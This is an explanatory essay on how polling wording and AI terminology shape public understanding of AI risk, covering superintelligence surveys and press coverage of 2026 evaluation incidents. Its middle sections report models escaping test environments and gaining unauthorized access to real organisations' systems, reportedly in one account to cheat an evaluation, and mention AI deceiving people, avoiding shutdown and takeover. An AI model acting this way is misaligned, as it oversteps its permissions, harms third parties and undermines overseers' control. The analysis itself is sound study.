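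Second Raven goes further and writes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, but its data can't show that. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, so someone who already disliked AI might have mentioned unemployment to justify that dislike. A stronger test would randomly assign people to think about either their own lives or the country before answering. Only 20% of Second Raven's respondents disagreed with the statement, about half the share in the Ipsos poll whose result it set out to explain, perhaps because the two surveys offered different answer options or used different samples.

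*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in two waves and found that acceptance of AI had fallen. It suggests that people's idea of AI may have changed between the waves, and that some who object to AI decisions may be imagining a far more autonomous system than the statistical models in use. It recommends giving different respondents different definitions of AI and comparing their answers.

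### How the answer options change the result

The answer options in a survey question can affect the results as much as its subject does. According to Good Morning America, 16% of people in Pew's February 2026 survey expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Pew also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", and most of the remaining 44% must have chosen one of these. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at around the same time about AI's impact on the country over the next decade. Its results were almost the same, with 17% expecting a positive impact and 42% a negative one.

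The Institute for Family Studies (2026) instead asked voters to choose among "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" and "exciting". The first two options got 36% and 35%, and the institute reported that 71% of Americans hold a negative view. But the question had no neutral option, and people can find something concerning and still be in favour of it. Many people who would have chosen Pew's middle option probably chose "concerning" here.

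When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. In the same survey, 57% said AI was moving too fast. These answers are consistent, because someone can be optimistic about AI's future and still think it is moving too fast.

The University of South Carolina's tracker gives the most favourable result, with a majority saying in December 2025 that AI had a positive effect on society. Pew's figure two months later was 16%. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen that far in two months. People may judge AI's present effects more favourably than its effects over 20 years, and Pew's middle option would have attracted some respondents with mildly positive views. The results of these polls vary so widely that a single figure could be cited to support almost any claim about public opinion.

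### Polls on superintelligence

Pollsters who ask about superintelligence usually have to explain it first, so they are measuring reactions to their own definitions. The polling firm Bryson Gillette has asked about it in two surveys. It conducted the first, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban. The second was the firm's own, which Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

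| | "Expert-level AI" | "Superhuman AI" | "Superintelligent AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey for | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Bryson Gillette |
| People asked | 2,000 US adults | The same 2,000 | 1,000 registered US voters |
| Date | 29 September–5 October 2025 | The same | Late September 2026 |
| Definition | Autonomous systems as good as skilled experts "across a wide range of tasks" | Systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance" at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion |
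| Main result | 56% wanted it never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable | 64% wanted it never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable | 58% opposed companies building it |

The first two columns can fairly be compared because the same people answered similar questions in the same week. They were more cautious about the more capable system, but some of the eight-point difference may be due to the wording. The description of expert-level AI mentioned critics who warn of "significant risks", while the description of superhuman AI said "extreme risks".

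The 64% and 58% figures don't show whether opposition rose or fell over the year, because they come from different questions. The 64% consists of 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would accept it after proof that people could control it and make it safe. Asked the 2026 question, someone in the second group might oppose companies building it now, or might support it on the assumption that they would make it safe first. Opposition in 2025 could therefore have been anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The 2026 result falls within that range, so it doesn't establish either a fall from 64% or a near doubling from 30%.

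The 2025 definition also sets a higher standard, since it requires AI to outperform the best humans by a significant margin. It comes with examples, such as systems that outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better AI, and adds that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks. That prediction is contested, and reading it may have made people more worried. The description also mentions "enormous benefits", so it isn't one-sided in favour of the Institute's position.

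The 2026 survey took place in the same period as Trump's speech and order renaming AI "super intelligence", so voters who had followed that news might have thought the word referred to ordinary AI. Bryson Gillette reduced this risk by defining the word, and any future poll that leaves it undefined will be harder to interpret. According to Mousicos, 61% also believed that people would keep little or no control over such a system.

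### Knowledge and caution

The 2025 survey also tested people's knowledge with 16 questions about what AI could already do. Those who answered at least 12 correctly were the most cautious. Of this group, 72% wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was shown to be safe, compared with 49% of those who answered seven or fewer correctly.

The link between knowledge and caution is partly a result of how Bryson Gillette measured knowledge, so it does not show that learning about AI makes people more cautious. The list included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and the answer key counted both as things AI could already do. A person who already believed alarming things about AI would have scored better on those questions. A pollster could avoid this by using only neutral questions, such as whether AI can translate a letter or recommend a film.

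Self-rated knowledge gave nearly the opposite result. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of those with low scores on the test. So a headline about what "people who understand AI" support or oppose depends on whether the pollster tested their knowledge or asked them to rate it themselves.

### Polls without a definition

Other pollsters ask about danger from AI without mentioning superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. An advocate who cited the 73% as proof that the public fears a runaway superintelligence would leave out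 this greater worry.

The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, avoids the problem of a threshold differently. In its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for "the most powerful AI systems". Some systems are always the most powerful, so voters could support this without having an opinion on whether superintelligence is possible.

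General questions about speed tend to get more moderate answers. An AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

That same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would permanently stop some AI development. The two results can both be true, because a person can want ordinary AI to continue more slowly and superintelligence never to arrive. But the article appeared on 10 September, and Sanders and Casar didn't release the bill until the 23rd, so the voters can only have been reacting to a description of it. The bill also combines a pause with a ban, so the 68% doesn't show how many would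 support either one alone.

The definition in the bill's summary makes this harder still because it covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, which is much closer to what Bryson Gillette called "expert-level AI" than to "superhuman AI". The most relevant figure from the 2025 survey is therefore the 56%, which includes people who would allow such systems once they were shown to be safe.

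## What shared vocabulary can do for public discussion of AI risk

The polls on superintelligence would be easier to compare if every pollster defined the word the same way. People who write about AI often claim more broadly that public debate would improve if journalists, companies and governments agreed on their terms. A misreported survey and a run of security incidents in 2026 are good tests of that claim, because in both cases people used different words for the same thing.

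### One survey under three names

In an explainer on ASI, Live Science reported that a survey of 2,778 AI researchers had found a 50% chance that ASI could appear by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey, which took place in October 2023. The 2047 forecast was for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast used answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 researchers.

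The two ideas overlap, because a machine that beat even the best workers at every task would count as ASI on the scale in *Levels of AGI*. The survey's standard is stricter than most definitions of ASI in some ways, since it requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers and exempts only work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. But it requires the machine only to be better than people, while Bostrom's definition and several others require it to be far better.

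Another question in the survey came closer to Bostrom's meaning. It asked how likely AI was to be "vastly better" than humans at all professions within a certain time after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years. Suppose AI can't be vastly better than people at everything before it is better at everything. Even if every scenario in which high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2047 also allowed the full 30 years, the chance of vastly better AI by 2047 would be:

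0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The true figure must be lower, because 2047 was only 24 years after the survey. The calculation is rough, since it multiplies an average forecast by a median answer to a different question. Still, if ASI means AI that is vastly better than people, the survey implies a chance well under 30%, whereas Live Science reported 50%.

Other outlets renamed the same concept. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) also called it superintelligence. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* called it human-level intelligence, although a machine that beats people at every task is well above human level. Someone who read both PYMNTS and Live Science might conclude that experts expect human-level AI and superintelligence in the same year, and so expect a very rapid intelligence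 explosion. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that vastly better AI would follow within two years.

Keeping the right term would have prevented these mistakes, but it wouldn't have made the forecast reliable. The survey asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That is nearly the same as doing every task, yet the date given for a 50% chance was 69 years later, in 2116. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. It may come from the wording, or from the questions about particular jobs that came just before.

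Even with an identical definition, the format of the question affected researchers' answers. Some estimated how many years it would take for the probability of high-level machine intelligence to reach a given level, such as 50%. Others estimated the probability for a given number of years. The first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Comparing forecasts therefore requires more than a shared definition.

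### How companies and the press described the test incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quoted that sentence but also wrote that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue", a description that isn't in Altman's quoted sentence.

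Other reporters disagreed about whether the models had meant to hack Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, wrote that the models did it "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Two days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) used the word "inadvertently". The following week Fortune (2026), which had published Kahn and Forlini's article, ran a heading that said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, blamed the instructions.

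These phrases suggest quite different things about intent and blame:

| Wording | What it suggests about intent | Whom it seems to blame |
|---|---|---|
| "Security incident" | Nothing | Nobody in particular |
| "Agent" | The system acts towards a goal | The system, or whoever it acts for |
| "Went rogue" | It disobeyed | The system |
| "Escaped" | It wanted to get out, or a barrier failed | The system, or whoever built the barrier |
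| "Hacked" | It broke in knowingly | The system |
| "By mistake" | It meant no harm | Nobody in particular |
| "Did exactly what it was told" | It had no aim beyond its instructions | Whoever gave the instructions |

"Escaped" is the hardest of these to judge because it doesn't always imply intent, as when gas escapes from a pipe. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained "unauthorized access" to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped", but denied that Claude had deliberately tried to. It explained that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown security flaw, whereas Claude had used an internet connection that was open by mistake.

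The next day, ABC News published *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), whose full headline added "on their own". The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) also described both companies, in a caption, as conceding that their models "had escaped". A journalist can defend the word, since most people would say that a prisoner who walked through an unlocked gate had escaped. Anthropic also had an interest in a milder description. But a reader of either article would think that Anthropic had used the word about Claude, when the company had drawn a distinction to avoid using it.

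"Rogue" attracted the most criticism. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word excuses companies, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from doing what they did. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* also advises reporters against making machines sound human. The word is misleading if readers take it to mean that a system had its own ambitions. But "rogue" is also commonly used for someone who does an assigned job in a harmful way, and that use doesn't excuse the employer. A rogue trader, for example, often breaks a bank's rules while trying to make money for the bank, and people who read about one usually ask why no manager noticed.

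Some evidence suggests that the word "agent" affects blame too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, reports Petersen and Almor's finding that when an AI system causes harm, describing it as an agent rather than an instrument changes how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators.

Neutral wording can also be a problem, because it can hide how serious an event was. On 5 August two outlets covered tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models had attacked real targets. The headline *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) suggests wild enthusiasm. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) could also describe something as minor as a model sending an extra email. Someone who read only Muncaster's headline wouldn't learn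 the main news, that the models had attacked "real people and organizations".

Anthropic later corrected its description of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests. The harness is the software that runs the model. In September, after more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned. It named two faults, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

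"Unauthorized access" was accurate in July and remained so in September, but the claims about the system's beliefs did not hold up. Reporters can therefore safely describe what a system did before anyone has investigated why, but they need separate evidence for words such as "secretly", "in order to cheat" and "inadvertently".

### What common terms make possible

Someone who wants to know whether AI incidents are becoming more common has to count them, and a count requires a rule about what to include. The OECD spent more than 18 months agreeing on one with experts and policymakers. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to any of four kinds of harm:

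- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, if a hospital's AI agent orders ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices, that is a hazard. If the patient takes the drug and falls ill, it is an incident.

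Neither definition refers to what the system intended. An official could therefore record the events of July 2026 without deciding whether the models had gone rogue or made a mistake. The definitions cover both development and use, so a company can't exclude an event just because it happened in a test.

Shared definitions don't settle every case. In one of the events that Anthropic reported, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. If the rows included customers' names and addresses, the event probably broke a privacy law and so was an incident. If they were a list of spare parts, an official would have to decide whether copying the list harmed the company's property, and two officials using the same definition could reasonably disagree.

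In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD also leaves countries free to choose which incidents they deal with, while aiming to let different countries' systems work together. This flexibility probably made agreement easier, but it makes incident counts harder to compare between countries. If two countries each have 100 incidents in a year, but one records all of them and the other records only the ten that injured someone, the first will look ten times as dangerous.

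Companies also have a practical reason to want common terms. techUK, which represents British technology firms, points out that companies need clear definitions to know what the law requires them to report. A firm that sells the same product in five countries would rather train its staff on one definition of "serious incident" than on five.

### Reasons to leave a word open

A definition can become outdated while people are still learning it. A law passed in 2020 that used the original meaning of "retrieval-augmented generation" would not cover most of the products now called that. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by defining a system by what it does, as the EU did, but this makes the law broader.

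Vague words also help people work together. A trade unionist who fears mass unemployment and a physicist who fears extinction can both sign a petition against superintelligence. If the organisers had first asked them to agree on a threshold for superintelligence, they might not have reached agreement. Treaties and party manifestos often use vague words in the same way, and this is not dishonest if everyone knows that the details will come later.

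Vagueness is most useful at the start of a campaign, but the details have to be settled eventually, especially in a criminal law, where vagueness is most harmful. Settling them can split a coalition, as the question of whether the Sanders–Casar ban covers AGI might.

Precise definitions also make it easier to stay just outside a rule. Suppose a law requires a safety audit for any agent that makes more than 100 tool calls without human approval. A developer could make the software stop after 99 calls, ask a clerk to click "continue", and start counting again. Similarly, if companies had to report incidents but not hazards, they would have reason to argue that no harm had occurred. Regulators can respond with a broader test, such as whether the approval was a real check. That makes evasion harder, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that the precise definition was meant to remove.

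These objections are to fixing one meaning for everybody, especially in law, not to writers explaining what they mean by a term. A journalist can explain in an article how a company uses "agent" without committing anyone else to that meaning, and can use a different definition next month if the technology changes.

### McDermott's warning about names

A precise definition can still mislead, because readers bring their own associations to the word. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which according to Dr. Dobb's first appeared in a newsletter for AI researchers in April 1976. One mistake he described was the "wishful mnemonic", which names part of a program after what the programmer hopes it does.

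Suppose a researcher writes a program and calls its main loop "UNDERSTAND". Readers of the code will tend to assume that the program understands something, but the researcher still has to show that it does. McDermott thought the person most likely to be misled was the researcher. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it had something to do with understanding.

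His test works on current products too. A buyer who hears "our G0034 handles customers' refunds" will ask what the product does, but one who hears "our agent" may imagine a competent employee and not ask. "Superintelligence" fails the test most clearly when a government uses it for a spam filter. "Retrieval-augmented generation" does better than either because it names a procedure, though "retrieval" may still suggest that the software fetches the right document.

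Researchers haven't taken McDermott's advice. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms that describe models as human were common in work on language models and becoming more common. They accept that such terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them can narrow research. For example, a researcher who thinks of a model as a kind of person may test it on exams written for people and overlook tests that would reveal more.

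*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a similar argument by Kambhampati and colleagues about the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. They argue that treating this text as human-like thinking gives people false confidence in the model, and that phrases such as "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate what models can do. The July incidents illustrate this danger, since Anthropic took what Claude wrote about a simulation as evidence of what Claude believed.

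If a programmer followed McDermott's remedy and named a program's 200 parts G0001 to G0200, the program would be almost impossible to discuss, and a news article written that way would be even harder to follow. His test is more useful for checking claims than for choosing names. A writer can keep the word "agent" and still ask what evidence for a claim about the product would remain if the product had a meaningless name.

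### Glossaries and advice to journalists

Several organisations publish vocabularies for AI. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have a joint standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989. NIST, the US standards agency, has a glossary that collects definitions from many existing documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, also has a glossary.

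A company can sign a contract that uses terms from an ISO standard, and a court can then look up their definitions. NIST's collection is more useful to someone who wants to see how different bodies use a word, but listing several definitions doesn't resolve the differences between them. The safety report's glossary defines terms as the report uses them, and nobody else has to adopt those definitions.

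Most people who read about AI in the news will never open any of these, so advice to journalists may matter more. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a column for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Davis argues that attributing human motives and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threats they appear to pose. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe what people build or use a system to do, to present people as the ones who act, and to avoid grand metaphors about thinking. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky, but suggest that having to stop and think may be good for writers.

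This advice would have prevented several of the errors in July, including "secretly", "in order to cheat" and Anthropic's claims about what Claude believed. But a writer who followed it too strictly could create a new error. "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face" suggests that people at OpenAI carried out the break-in and chose the target. "OpenAI ran a test in which its software broke into Hugging Face" is better, because it identifies who was responsible for the test without implying that anyone planned the break-in.

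The strict version also makes some findings harder to report. Anthropic used the human word "recklessness" for a pattern it could test for, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. This was a different problem from a badly configured network, and it needs a different fix. A reporter who avoided all human-like words would need a sentence or two to explain the difference, and some editors would cut them.

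### Giving up the word "superintelligence"

Some people who worry that AI could take over the world have considered accepting looser uses of the word "superintelligence". In an online discussion among people who study AI risk, one participant pointed out that many now use it for systems that are only somewhat better than humans, or better only at some tasks. He thought defending the older meaning forever would be exhausting, and proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for the case he feared most, an AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could not hope to outmanoeuvre it.

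The phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" was deliberately awkward. People will borrow a short, appealing name for other things, but hardly anyone wants to use this one in casual conversation or put it on a product. Plain "superintelligence" would remain available for weaker systems, which people also need to discuss. He worried about those too, because a society that ran huge numbers of moderately superintelligent systems might gradually lose power to them.

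Other participants raised several objections:

- The word already has a good definition in Bostrom's book, and no existing system meets it. On this view, people who care about clear thinking shouldn't abandon a word as soon as advertisers start to misuse it.
- "Overwhelming" describes a relationship between an AI and the world's defences. A system might overwhelm a badly prepared society without being vastly more intelligent than it. One participant preferred "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly.
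- The term could blur the difference between an AI that nobody can control and an AI that could quickly build one. People might still be able to supervise the second kind, so they should plan for it differently.
- It isn't clear what counts as one AI. If a million copies can coordinate, comparing a single copy with humanity could badly underestimate them.

The proposer replied to the second objection that this was an advantage of the term, because if the danger depends on both the AI and the world, people can reduce it either by not building such a system or by strengthening their defences. This is fair, but it means better defences could change whether a system qualifies, as with ControlAI's definition.

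The misreported survey suggests a further problem, which is that journalists may replace a precise term with a familiar one. The survey's organisers had already tried a similar approach with "high-level machine intelligence", an awkward name with a specific definition that no company seems likely to put on a product. Journalists changed it to "superintelligence" and "human-level intelligence" because readers know those words. "Overwhelming superintelligence" would be even easier to change, since an editor short of space could delete the first word. The phrase may well help specialists talk to each other, but journalists are unlikely to keep it in headlines.

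Another suggestion from similar discussions is to avoid the word "superintelligence" in arguments. People often ask whether someone "believes in superintelligence", which combines several questions that have different answers. A person might expect AI to outperform every scientist by 2030 but doubt that it could take over a country. If two people who disagree each write down what they expect to happen and by when, they may find they disagree about less than they thought, and they can later check who was right.

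### Whether any remedy improves understanding

Plenty of evidence shows that words affect how people judge AI. Petersen and Almor's finding about blame fits with the experiments by Langer and colleagues on different names for the same system. But evidence that a word changes people's opinions does not show that a better word would make those opinions more accurate.

None of the remedies described here appears to come with a test of whether it improves public understanding. The OECD's definitions may well help officials keep consistent records, which was their main purpose, but that is little evidence of what newspaper readers learn. Critics of current language also haven't established how much harm it does. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that AI terms distort people's understanding and misdirect public concern. The distortion is plausible, given how the press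 reported the survey, but the misdirected concern is more doubtful, because Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less worried about AI's present harms.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether defining or replacing disputed terms helps readers understand an article. One group would read a real article about an AI incident, a second would read it with a short glossary, and a third would read a version that replaces the disputed terms with descriptions. All three groups would then answer factual questions, such as whether a person had approved the system's action and whether the system could still do it today. The version with descriptions seems likely to work best, because readers often skip glossaries, but this is a guess until somebody runs the experiment.

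### Rewriting a news sentence

Sentences like this invented one appeared often in 2026: "A rogue AI agent with superhuman hacking skills escaped from a laboratory and attacked a hospital." It is dramatic and might even be defensible, but a reader can't tell from it how worried to be.

A reporter could ask what the system did, what it had access to, who controlled it, and whom it had outperformed. With the answers, the sentence might become:

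"An AI program broke into a hospital's appointment system on Tuesday and copied 300 patients' records. Its developer, a software firm in Leeds, had told it to find a password on a practice network, but had mistakenly left the test computer connected to the internet. The firm's engineers could have stopped the program at any time, but none was watching. The program found a way in within 40 minutes, while a security expert the hospital hired afterwards took two days to find the same flaw."

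This version doesn't need "rogue" or "escaped", because readers can see that the program left the practice network and that people had made that possible. It also replaces "superhuman" with the fact that the program found one flaw much faster than one expert did. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the program would beat the best experts or could do anything else.

The new version is more than five times as long, too long for a headline. "AI program breaks into hospital during unsupervised test" would fit and is still more informative than the original. Reporters often won't have all the answers, but if the firm refuses to say whether anyone was watching, the article can report that, and readers will know what to ask next.
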